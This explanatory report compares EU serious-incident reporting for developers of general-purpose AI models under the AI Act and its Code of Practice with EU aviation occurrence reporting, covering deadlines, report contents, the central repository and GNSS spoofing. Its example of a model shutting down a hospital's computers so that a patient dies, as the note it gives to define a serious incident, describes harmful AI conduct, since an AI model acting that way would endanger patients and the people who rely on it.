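# Reporting serious AI incidents under the EU Code of Practice, compared with EU aviation occurrence reporting

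## The two reporting duties and who they bind

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This duty began on 2 August 2025. The EU first legislated a comparable duty for civil aviation in 2003. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and the organisations they work for must report events that put an aircraft or a person at risk. The main rules are now in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*.

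### Why safety regulators collect reports

In recital 5 of the 2014 regulation (recitals are the numbered reasons that come before the articles of an EU law), the EU's lawmakers wrote, "Accidents are often preceded by safety-related incidents and deficiencies." They added that experience had shown that learning from accidents alone is of limited use in bringing further improvements. Suppose that crews at five airlines each find that the same type of valve sticks, and nobody is harmed. Each airline sees only one odd fault, but an authority that holds all five reports can see that the valve is defective and act before it causes an accident. In recital 2, the lawmakers were also concerned that the number of accidents could rise, because the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade while traffic was growing.

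Such reports are hard to collect because the person who knows about a mistake is often the person who made it. In recital 33, the European Union therefore bases the whole system on trust between the reporter and the body that receives the report. Confidentiality rules and limits on who may see the data follow from this. The information may be used to improve safety but not to attribute blame or liability. Article 1 makes this rule binding by stating that prevention is the "sole objective" of occurrence reporting.

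### The duty on AI developers

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. In practice, the first test is computing power, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission is reviewing this threshold.

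Article 55 sets out the heavier duties, and Article 55(1)(c) covers incidents. The developer must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act binds companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This includes Californian or Chinese developers with European customers.

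*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in recital 31 that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. A national authority may receive a copy of an incident report, but it cannot take enforcement action against the developer under this part of the Act.

For the first year, developers could not be fined for breaching the duty. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates, brought in the chapter on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025 but left out Article 101, the basis for fining their developers. Article 101 and the Commission's powers to investigate developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duty began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of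 Practice now available* (2025), a notice from a British society for technology law. The 2026 amendments also allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but only for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. These penalties do not apply to the duty to report under Article 55.

### The Code and its signatories

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers more exact guidance than the phrase "without undue delay". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose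 models carry systemic risk. It contains the incident rules, which set deadlines in days that depend on the kind of harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, call it an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. They also sit in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works on applying the Code coherently.

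The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own and only helps companies meet those they already have. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and note that they grant no presumption of conformity. That presumption, which European harmonised standards carry, means that a company that follows the text counts as compliant until somebody proves otherwise. The same amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has therefore not broken the law by that fact alone, but it would still have to explain to the AI Office how it met Article 55.

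In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed only the safety and security chapter. The incident rules affect fewer than 21 companies, since most signatories are smaller firms. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, is unlikely to owe the AI Office an incident report soon. The absence of Meta, and of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among China's best-known developers, matters more.

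A developer of a model with systemic risk has to report serious incidents even if it has not signed the Code. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a developer that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta has not signed, but if it has such a model on the European market, it has to report serious incidents just as OpenAI does. However, nobody has agreed with Meta in advance what counts as undue delay, so the AI Office would have to argue the point with the company case by case.

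### Article 73, a separate duty

Article 73 of the same Act sets a separate reporting duty, which news reports and legal briefings often confuse with the developers' duty. It covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive purposes, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, or an AI component in a medical device. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the country where the incident occurred.

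The European Commission's *Article 73* is much more precise than Article 55. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the system's user became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if a person has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

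The European Commission's consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The amendments of July 2026 did not change that date, but they postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. In recital 40, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but will bind nobody until December 2027, because no system is high-risk in law before then. Even afterwards, it will not cover most systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design.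 Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

None of this changes the developers' duty, which has applied since August 2025, but the two duties will overlap for some companies. Under the amended Article 75, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will in most cases report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the AI Office will pass the information on. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could then owe the AI Office reports under both Article 55 and Article 73 for a single event. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55, and advises companies subject to both to align their procedures.

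In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission says it wants reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to provide early warning, much as in aviation, and "clear accountability for providers". EU lawmakers ruled out the second purpose for aviation reports when they made prevention the sole objective. An AI company that reports an incident involving a high-risk system will know that the report may also be used to hold it responsible.

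### The aviation rules and their institutions

The EU's first general law on aviation occurrence reporting was Directive 2003/42/EC. A directive sets aims that each member state writes into its own law, so practice could vary between countries. The 2014 regulation replaced it, according to *Regulation 376/2014* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. A regulation applies directly and in the same words throughout the EU.

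Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires every member state and every aviation organisation in the EU, including airlines, airports and maintenance firms, to run one system for mandatory reports and another for voluntary ones. Organisations send the reports they collect to their country's competent authority, usually the civil aviation authority, but those certified or approved by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report to EASA instead. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* gives the purpose as informing industry and regulators about the risks they face. Organisations must also analyse their own reports and deal with the hazards they find. According to recital 28 of the regulation, supervision by authorities does not relieve them of that responsibility.

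Regulation 996/2010 separately governs accident investigation. Each member state has a safety investigation authority, such as the BEA in France, which establishes why an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed. According to recital 3, the 2014 regulation must not interfere with that work. Accidents must be notified under both laws. Investigators have full access to the occurrence reports, partly so that they can decide which incidents deserve an inquiry. The AI Act sets up no such body. The company investigates an AI incident first, and the office that reviews its inquiry can also fine it.

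### Two meanings of "serious incident"

The AI Act and EU aviation law both use the term "serious incident", but define it differently. *Article 73* of the AI Act uses the definition in Article 3, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms, including a person's death. An event that leads to none of these harms is not a serious incident under the Act, however alarming it is.

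In aviation, a serious incident is an event in which an accident very nearly occurred. The 2014 regulation takes this definition from the accident-investigation law. If two airliners miss each other by a few dozen metres, that is a serious incident even though no passenger is hurt. If they collide, it is an accident instead.

What the Code calls a serious incident corresponds to an accident in aviation. Aviation uses "serious incident" for the counterpart of the Code's "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident in the Code's sense could have happened but did not. For example, if a model shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies because they can't be treated, that is a serious incident under the Code. If an engineer stops the model in time to prevent this, it is a near miss. Aviation also has a wider term, "occurrence", for any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft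 or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Reporting is mandatory for occurrences that may represent a significant risk, so the threshold is far below actual harm.

### Who does the reporting

Regulation 376/2014 defines a "reporter" as a natural person, not a company. Article 4 lists the people who must report: the captain, or the next in command if the captain cannot do it; those who design, build or maintain aircraft; the engineer who signs an aircraft back into service; air traffic controllers; and ground staff, including those who fuel, load and de-ice the aircraft. Each of them must personally report within days. The report normally goes into the employer's system, and the employer must then send it on to the authority. If that route fails, the person can report to the member state or to EASA. People who are not on the list can report voluntarily, and voluntary reports can also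 cover events outside the mandatory duty.

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the developer and the Code applies to the signatory, both of which are companies. The researcher who first notices that a model has done damage has no duty under either text to tell the AI Office. The company decides whether the event meets the definition of a serious incident and writes the report. An airline makes similar judgements, but it knows that the captain and the mechanic were each obliged to report the same event and may already have done so.

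## One aviation event reported under Regulation 376/2014

On 1 March, an airliner taxis out for departure at an EU airport in heavy rain. The controller tells the crew to stop short of the runway. The captain takes the wrong taxiway, misses the painted stop line and rolls onto the edge of the runway at 19:40, while another airliner is about a minute from landing on it. The controller sees the mistake and tells the second crew to abandon the landing and climb away. Nobody is hurt, and neither aircraft is damaged.

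This event is invented, but it is of a type pilots and controllers know well, called a runway incursion. In a runway incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway, or in the protected area around it, when it should not be. Nobody was harmed, so the event would not be a serious incident if the AI Act's definition applied to airports. Under Regulation 376/2014, however, several people must report it within three days, and the work that follows can last until June.

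### The people who must report it

Article 4 of the regulation sets up the mandatory stream. A report is mandatory if an occurrence may represent a significant risk to aviation safety and belongs to one of four groups. The European Union defines these as occurrences related to:

- the operation of the aircraft, such as collisions, fuel problems or a pilot falling ill;
- technical conditions, maintenance and repair, such as cracks in the structure or a failed system;
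- air navigation services and facilities, which include air traffic control;
- aerodromes and ground services, such as baggage handling and de-icing.

The incursion belongs to three of these groups at once, because it concerns a crew, a controller and an airport.

The captain of the taxiing aircraft must report the event, even though his report will describe his own mistake. The controller and the captain who broke off the landing must also report it, as must the airport's safety managers once they learn of it. Article 4 contains no exemption for cases where someone else has already reported. Under Recital 38, if the controller's report mentions the captain of the taxiing aircraft and he has intentionally failed to file his own, he should lose the protection the regulation otherwise gives him and face penalties.

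A pilot's duty to report depends on the aircraft and its operator, not on where the event happened. A captain flying for an EU airline would also have to report the wrong turn if he had made it in Dubai. A captain flying for a non-EU airline, in an aircraft registered outside the EU, would not have to report a wrong turn in Paris under Article 4. The controller in Paris would still have to report it, so the French authority would learn of it.

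### The list of reportable events

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) has five annexes listing in detail occurrences that "may represent a significant risk", so pilots don't have to judge many cases themselves. Four annexes correspond to the four groups, and the fifth is a simpler list for light aircraft, gliders and balloons. As adopted, the annex on the operation of aircraft alone had 73 entries.

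One of them is "Actual or potential taxiway or runway incursion." The same entry appears in the annexes on air navigation and on aerodromes, so it applies to the controller and the airport's staff as well as the captain. Because the entry includes potential incursions, the captain might still have had to report if he had braked with his nose wheel on the stop line.

Other entries show how low the threshold is:

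- "Any rejected take-off."
- "Wildlife strike including bird strike."
- Crew fatigue that affects, or could affect, the crew's ability to fly safely.
- Aircraft components that somebody assembled or installed wrongly, if an inspection meant for another purpose brings this to light.

Some entries call for judgement. For example, a crew that misunderstands a radio message must report it only if the misunderstanding endangered someone or could have done so. Many other entries need no such judgement, so a captain who stops a take-off because of a warning light must report it even if the light turns out to be faulty. The Commission also added a remark that people must not treat the headings as limits, so an event listed under take-off and landing is still reportable if it happens in another phase of flight.

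According to EASA, the regulation does not apply to crew members' reports about commercial or quality problems that have no bearing on safety. It also does not apply to automatic sources, such as the programmes airlines use to monitor flight data or the software that analyses radar tracks. The airline's computers may well have recorded the aircraft crossing the line on 1 March, but the duty to report it falls on the people who were there.

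For some drones, the duty to report does depend on harm. Since a 2018 amendment, the regulation has excluded occurrences involving drones that need no certificate or declaration, unless the occurrence killed or seriously injured someone or involved an aircraft with people on board. The regulation therefore covers a small drone that strays over a runway in front of an airliner, but not one that falls into an empty field. The harm threshold for these drones resembles the AI Act's, but aviation also requires a report when an aircraft with people on board is involved, even if no one is hurt.

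### The voluntary stream

Suppose that ten days before the incursion, a first officer at the same airline noticed that the labels of two taxiways almost overlapped on the airport chart on the crew's tablets. She asked the tower, took the correct taxiway and reached the runway without trouble. She did not have to report the chart, because no event had taken place and in any case she was not the captain. She could still report it voluntarily under Article 5.

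Article 5 covers occurrences outside the mandatory duty and any other safety-related information that the reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard. She therefore does not have to show that the chart is dangerous. Her airline has to offer this channel, which was optional under the old directive, according to SKYbrary.

The airline must send a voluntary report to its competent authority or EASA only if the matter may involve an actual or potential aviation safety risk. It must do so "in a timely manner", with no set number of days. A member state can also require the organisations that report to it to hand over all their voluntary reports. Without such a rule, the airline's safety office could have judged the chart untidy but harmless in February and kept the report to itself. That judgement would be hard to defend after 1 March.

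Organisations may keep mandatory and voluntary reports in a single system. Under the Commission's guidance in EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, authorities should handle both kinds of report from organisations in the same way.

Article 5 also lets states, EASA and organisations set up other reporting channels. Industry or staff associations may help run these channels, which may send reports to bodies other than the competent authority. A pilots' association could therefore help run a channel for people who would rather not report to their employer.

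### The deadlines

The captain has 72 hours to report from the moment he becomes aware of the occurrence. He realised what he had done immediately, at 19:40 on 1 March, so he must report by 19:40 on 4 March. If he had believed he had stopped in time and learned otherwise only when a colleague showed him the ground radar recording on 3 March, he would have had until 6 March.

The regulation excuses a late report only if "exceptional circumstances" prevented the person from reporting on time, and it does not define them. A busy roster presumably would not count. Being in hospital presumably would, although the duty would then pass to the next crew member in command. Member states cannot set a shorter limit. EASA gives the example of a national law that requires reports within 36 hours, which it treats as contrary to the regulation.

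The airline must then report to the authority as soon as possible, and at the latest 72 hours after it became aware of the occurrence. Article 4(8) makes no exception for exceptional circumstances. If the captain files his report on the evening of 4 March, and the airline had heard nothing before, the airline has until the evening of 7 March. This assumes that the captain's knowledge does not count as the airline's knowledge, since otherwise both limits would expire together on 4 March. The assumption seems sound because under Article 4(8) the airline's duty follows the "notification of an occurrence". But if the airport telephones the airline's operations centre on the night of the event, the airline is aware on 1 March and would be taking a risk by waiting for the captain's form.

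The other reporters have separate deadlines. If the controller files her report on the evening of 1 March, her employer must inform the authority by the evening of 4 March. The authority may therefore learn of the incursion before the captain reports it.

Two further deadlines concern the analysis. If the airline finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and any action it plans within 30 days of the captain's report, so by 3 April. An airline that takes the full 72 hours to make its own report therefore has only 27 days left. Where the rules require final results, the airline must send them as soon as they are available and "in principle" within three months of the notification, so by 4 June. This wording leaves room for a difficult inquiry to take longer. For this second deadline, Article 13(4) does not repeat that the notification is the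 reporter's, but nothing in it points to a different starting date.

The authority must also send the report to the European Central Repository, the EU's database of occurrences, within 30 days of entering it in the national database. It must add information on the analysis within two months of storing that information. According to EASA, the time between receiving a report and registering it should be negligible, because compatible software allows immediate entry. In practice, the 30 days therefore start when the report arrives.

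| Step | Who acts | When the clock starts | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual report | Captain | Captain becomes aware, 1 March | 72 hours | 4 March |
| Report to the authority | Airline | Airline becomes aware, 4 March | 72 hours | 7 March |
| Preliminary results and planned action | Airline | Captain's report, 4 March | 30 days | 3 April |
| Transfer to the repository | Authority | Entry in national database, 7 March | 30 days | 6 April |
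| Final results | Airline | Captain's report, 4 March | Three months, in principle | 4 June |
| Transfer of the follow-up | Authority | Storage in national database, 4 June | Two months | 4 August |

These are the latest dates if everyone uses all the time available. If the captain reports on the evening of the event, the later dates fall about three days earlier.

If the two aircraft had come close enough for this to be an aviation serious incident, the accident-investigation law would also have required a notification.

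### What the report must contain

Article 7 and Annex I of the regulation set a minimum content for the reports that organisations and authorities store in their databases. Eight headings apply to every occurrence. For the incursion, the airline's entry might look like this:

| Heading | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Aircraft crossed stop line onto active runway |
| Filing information | Airline's name, file number, status "open" |
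| When | 1 March, in universal time (UTC) |
| Where | Country and airport |
| Classification | Incident; runway incursion |
| Narrative | Free text in a stated language: rain, wrong taxiway, order to climb away |
| Events | Type of event, from a standard list |
| Risk classification | The airline's own rating of the risk |

Other fields depend on what the occurrence involved. For an aircraft, they include the registration, call sign, model, operator, phase of flight, last departure point and planned destination, and whether the weather was relevant. For air traffic control, they include the name of the unit and whether its service contributed to the event. For an airport, they include a location code. There are also fields for damage and the number of people injured. People's names are absent because the regulation forbids authorities to record personal details in their databases.

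These fields are compulsory for mandatory reports and apply to voluntary ones "to the best extent possible". The authority may enter "unknown" for a detail that the airline or the reporter did not supply, but should avoid this where it can and complete the entry later. The databases must also work with ECCAIRS, the software that member states share, and with the standard occurrence vocabulary of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. A Portuguese and a Finnish authority can then search for runway incursions using the same code, even if their narratives are in different languages.

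The airline first rates the risk of the incursion. The authority must then review the rating, change it if necessary and endorse it under a common European scheme, so it can raise the rating if the airline tries to play down the incursion.

### Who handles the report inside the airline

The captain's report normally goes to someone other than the manager who decides on his promotion. Under Article 6, every organisation must designate one or more people to handle reports independently, from collection and evaluation to analysis and storage. They must do this in a way that prevents the information from being used for purposes other than safety and keeps the identities of the reporter and others in the report confidential. In recital 34, the EU suggests clearly separating the department that handles reports from the rest of the organisation.

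The safety office is independent only within the company, since the airline still employs its staff. This independence protects the captain more from curious colleagues than from a determined chief executive. Article 16 sets the legal limits on what an employer may do to him.

Small organisations would struggle to keep a separate office. A flying school with four instructors can agree a simplified procedure with the authority or share the work with similar organisations. Recital 7 also provides for outsourcing the work to specialised entities that the authority has approved, but the organisation remains accountable for the result.

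Member states must also appoint one or more competent authorities to process reports independently. These can be the civil aviation authority, the safety investigation authority or another independent body in the EU.

### Finding the hazard and acting on it

Article 13 requires the airline to analyse reported occurrences, individually and in groups, to identify hazards. The captain's report alone suggests that he was in a hurry and got lost in the rain. When the safety office reads it with the first officer's report from February, the confusing chart becomes a likely cause. A third report, such as one from a crew that took the same wrong turn in January but noticed the mistake sooner, would be further evidence of this.

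Once the airline has found a hazard, it must decide on suitable corrective or preventive action and carry it out in a timely manner. It might ask the chart supplier to move the labels, and warn crews about the junction until the new chart arrives. It must also monitor whether the action has taken place and whether it works. If the airline corrects the chart in April and two more wrong turns follow in May, the correction has not solved the problem and the airline must reconsider what to do.

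The controller's employer and the airport have to do the same with the reports they hold. The airport might conclude that its stop line is hard to see in heavy rain and install lights, while the air traffic service might change how it words its instructions at that junction. Article 13 does not require these organisations to analyse the event jointly. The authority receives results from each of them, so it is better placed to notice if they disagree, for example if the airline blames the paint and the airport blames the crew.

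Finally, the airline must regularly inform its employees and contractors about the analysis and follow-up of occurrences that led to action. The reason, given in recital 27, is that feedback encourages people to report. The airline does not have to inform staff about other occurrences or write back to the person who reported. If the safety office had dismissed the first officer's report in February, she might never have heard why. People who report directly to an authority should receive feedback "where applicable and when possible", but this appears only in the recitals.

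### What the authority can demand

According to EASA, the authority can close an occurrence on receipt if a first assessment shows that no further action or analysis is necessary. It should look at the case again if the organisation sends a follow-up, or if new information casts doubt on the assessment, such as a report on the same occurrence from a different source. For example, if the authority closes the case because the airline's report describes an aircraft that stopped "slightly beyond the line", it should reopen the case when it receives air traffic control's report of the order to climb away.

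The 30-day duty to report preliminary results applies only if the airline's own analysis identifies an actual or potential risk, so the airline has some say in what it reports back. Article 13(4) partly limits this discretion by allowing the authority to request preliminary or final results if it has been notified of an occurrence but has not received a complete follow-up.

If the authority concludes that the airline's action will not fix the problem, or that the airline has not carried it out properly, it must make sure the airline takes further appropriate action. If the airline's only response to the incursion were to send the captain on a refresher course, the authority, which also knows about the chart, could insist on a corrected chart. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the regulation, and recital 51 mentions organisations that do not analyse the information they collect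 or do not act on the deficiencies they find.

Under the guidance, the authority need not set up inspections of organisations over which it has no general oversight, such as ground handling companies and small aerodromes. The authority should still analyse what they send and judge whether their action is appropriate.

When an individual reports directly to the authority, no employer has sent in an analysis. Article 13(6) and (7) then require the member state or EASA to look for the hazard, decide on action, carry it out and monitor the result. An AI developer's employee who reported directly to the AI Office would benefit greatly from a similar duty on the office.

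### Uneven quality and missing reports

In its 2020 review, the European Commission credited the regulation with making reports more complete and of higher quality, and with increasing the number submitted and stored. It also recorded difficulties in putting the rules into practice. An evaluation published by the European Commission (2021) the following February found that the regulation had contributed to the overall improvement in EU aviation safety.

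Neither finding shows how many events go unreported. Reports may increase because people report a larger share of events, because more events happen, or both. A missing report usually leaves no trace, but aviation has a partial remedy because several people must report the same event. In an invented example, controllers report 100 runway incursions in a year and captains report 80, with 60 events in both sets, so 120 different events are reported. If captains and controllers reported independently of each other, the true total would be about 133 (100 × 80 ÷ 60), and around 13 events would be missing from both sets. Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a captain who hears the controller's alarm knows that a report is coming. Still, an authority can compare the two sets and ask an airline why its captains' reports are missing. The AI Office cannot make this comparison if a developer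 is the only source of reports about its own model.

In recital 13, the European Union warned that inaccurate data could mislead analysts, misdirect effort and weaken confidence in the reporting system. Organisations and authorities must therefore check their data, especially for differences between the first report and the version in the database. But countries may apply the rules differently because, as EASA concedes, EU laws can contain vague provisions that result from political compromise. EASA's guidance is partly meant to prevent this. Yet confusion has persisted, and EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, which answers frequent questions, describes the legal requirements as easy to get confused by.

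The risk ratings took the longest to standardise. The Commission was due to develop the common European scheme by 15 May 2017, but EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022) give 1 January 2023 as the starting date for the regulation on how to apply it. Organisations had to rate the risk of each occurrence from November 2015, and until the scheme was in place authorities did not have to check those ratings against a common standard. Two countries' risk ratings for runway incursions in 2018, for example, may therefore be based on different methods.

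## What aviation does with the reports: the central repository and satellite-navigation interference

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the report on the hypothetical runway incursion of 1 March reaches the European Central Repository, a database meant to hold occurrence reports from the whole EU, on 6 April. The European Union explains in recital 30 that national systems working in isolation are less efficient than a network whose members exchange information. Suppose the supplier of the confusing airport chart had made the same mistake on its charts for airports in four countries. Each authority might see one wrong turn in the rain, and only an analyst who can read all four reports would suspect the charts.

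### One database and one vocabulary

National authorities share software called ECCAIRS (European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems), whose categories come from ADREP, the vocabulary of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The categories let an analyst count runway incursions across Europe in a few seconds, but a detail such as overlapping labels on a chart appears only in the free-text narrative. A new kind of hazard may fit none of the categories well, so at first analysts depend even more on the narrative.

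According to the Irish Aviation Authority, the Commission's research and transport departments agreed with EASA in 2017 to move the technical work on ECCAIRS to the agency. In 2020 EASA released ECCAIRS 2, which combines the portal for filing reports, the national databases and the central repository in one web-based system. A board of nine representatives, elected from a larger steering committee, meets every quarter to oversee the system.

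The Commission is still legally responsible for managing the repository, because the 2018 amendment to Regulation 376/2014 did not change Article 8(1), which gives it that task. In practice, EASA develops, hosts and maintains the platform on the Commission's behalf, according to the agency's *ECCAIRS System Management*.

### What goes in and who may look

Authorities have 30 days to transfer a report to the central repository, and must then update it whenever they learn more that bears on safety. For accidents and serious aviation incidents, they also send the preliminary facts during the investigation and later the final report, with an English summary if there is one.

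Under Article 9(3), an authority that identifies a matter that may require safety action in another member state must forward the information there as soon as possible. For example, if the Portuguese authority found that a batch of brake parts was cracking, and knew that a Polish airline used the same parts, it would have to alert the Polish authority straight away.

The repository also gives member states access to reports filed in another country about events on their own territory. If a captain with a Spanish airline takes a wrong turn at Athens airport, he reports it to his airline, which reports it to the Spanish authority. The Greek authority oversees the airport and may need his account just as much. In recital 19, the European Union lists access to such reports as one purpose of the exchange.

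Aviation safety regulators and safety investigation authorities in the EU have full online access to the repository. Article 10 allows other "interested parties" to request information from it. These are people or bodies that are in a position to help improve aviation safety and belong to a category listed in the regulation's second annex, so a journalist would struggle to qualify.

An interested party in the EU applies to its national contact point, and one outside the EU applies to the Commission. The contact point judges case by case whether the request is justified and practicable, and supplies only what the stated purpose strictly requires. For example, a manufacturer of cockpit displays could ask for reports about its own displays. For reports about its rivals' displays, it would normally get totals or anonymised reports, and would need a detailed written justification to get more.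 It could use the information only for the purpose on its request form, and could not pass it on without the provider's written consent.

The contact point can also send some parties anonymised information regularly, so they don't have to apply each time. It cannot release anything from the repository about an accident investigation that is still open. The Commission shares a list of all requests and their outcomes with every contact point, so a company refused in one country cannot easily get the information by applying in another.

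### Why every report gets a risk score

The common European risk classification scheme scores an event by the severity of the accident it could have led to and the probability that it would have escalated that far. The incursion of 1 March hurt nobody, but it would probably get a high score, because two airliners could have collided on the runway and little besides the controller's quick reaction prevented it. A bird strike that dented the nose would normally score much lower, even though it caused more damage. In recital 14, the European Union gives two reasons for scoring every report. An authority should be able to see from a high score on a single report that it needs to act fast, and from the combined scores of thousands of reports which kinds of event carry the most risk. Neither use would work if each country had its own scale, or if authorities scored only the events that already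 looked alarming.

### From the analysts to the European safety plan

Article 14 requires the Commission, EASA and the national authorities to analyse the repository's contents together, through a network of aviation safety analysts. EASA helps to prepare and organise the network's meetings. The members can decide by consensus to invite observers, including people from the industry.

The network's findings feed into the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which sets out the main risks to aviation in Europe and what EASA and the member states will do about them. One volume, the safety risk portfolio, lists known safety issues. EASA works with the analysts' network and with separate groups of authorities and companies that analyse safety data together to update the list. EASA's *EPAS Volume III 'Safety Risk Portfolios' 2026 Edition* (2025) added two issues: fires in parts of the aircraft that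 the crew cannot reach in flight, and synthetic jet fuel that does not meet its specification.

For listed issues that need a response, EASA prepares a "best intervention strategy". In its strategy for satellite-navigation interference, for example, EASA assesses the risks, identifies weak or missing safeguards and proposes measures. These measures can then become actions in the plan, such as new rules, research, training material or tasks for member states. Each member state must also use what it learns from its own reports in its national safety programme.

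### Jamming and spoofing since 2022

Airliners use satellite navigation, such as the American GPS and the EU's Galileo, to find their position and keep exact time. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, altitude or time. Pilots usually notice jamming at once, but a spoofed receiver can show a believable position many kilometres from the real one. Bandieri (2024), in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities*, a presentation on EASA's response, describes the interference as most likely a side effect of electronic warfare.

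EASA issued its first safety information bulletin on satellite-navigation interference on 17 March 2022. The bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage Leading to Navigation / Surveillance Degradation* (2022), lists four areas where interference had intensified since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February: the Baltic around Kaliningrad, eastern Finland, the Black Sea, and the eastern Mediterranean with northern Iraq. Some aircraft had changed their route or destination because they could not land safely.

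EASA based this on data from the analysts' network, open sources and EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. Occurrence reports therefore helped to reveal the hazard but were not the only evidence, and the bulletin does not break down what each source contributed. The dates also suggest that the analysts did not wait for reports to accumulate in the repository. A report of interference on 24 February would not have reached the repository until 1 April if the crew, the airline and the authority had each taken the full time allowed.

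Reports from crews became more important as the interference changed. Bandieri maps where spoofing reached aircraft below 4,000 feet on three dates between August 2023 and May 2024, and lists new types of event that EASA had learned of through reports. These included false signals during takeoff or landing, and steep climbs made without the controller's agreement because of a false alarm.

Written reports can help explain these climbs. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a false signal places the aircraft beside a mountain, the system warns the crew to pull up. A crew that obeys may climb towards another aircraft, because the pull-up warning takes priority over traffic warnings. A recording of the signal can show that the receiver was wrong, but only the crew or the controller can explain why the aircraft suddenly climbed.

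### How many events there are

Published counts suggest strong growth, but they measure different things. When FTN News' *German Flights Disrupted by GPS Spoofing Surge in 2025* (2025) appeared, the Swedish Transport Agency had recorded 733 incidents, compared with 55 in all of 2023. BB.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) reports that cases in Latvia increased dozens-fold over the years before falling slightly for the first time in 2026, and that EASA receives a report of each case. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, found that losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, but that figure comes from its exchange of flight data, not from crew reports (AIN, 2025).

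In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, Simon Innocent, a director at the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, says EASA reported 6,000 spoofing events across Europe in 2024, a quarter of them during approach to landing. He says the real number is believed to be 50 times higher. That ratio is doubtful, because Honeywell sells protection against spoofing and Innocent does not explain the estimate. Still, many events plausibly go unreported on routes where crews meet interference on almost every flight.

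In guidance on EASA's website, the analysts' network describes the number of reports on satellite-navigation interference as a burden for airlines, air traffic services and authorities. Most reports of jamming that had no effect on safety gave the analysts little or nothing new, because automatic data already showed where the jamming was.

That data comes from airliners, which continually broadcast their position with a grade from 0 to 11 for how reliable it is. At grade 11 the true position is within 7.5 metres of the broadcast one, while at grade 0 it could be more than 20 nautical miles (37 km) away. EASA treats grade 7 as the border between good and bad. For each block of airspace, it calculates the share of the day's aircraft with a bad grade. It counts a bad grade only if the aircraft had a good signal earlier in its flight and several aircraft have the problem in the same area. Spoofing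 can make an aircraft seem to jump faster than is physically possible. EASA then compares these results with the occurrence reports to confirm what happened. In one weekly list from the second half of 2026, 43 regions had signs of interference, including six with signs of spoofing.

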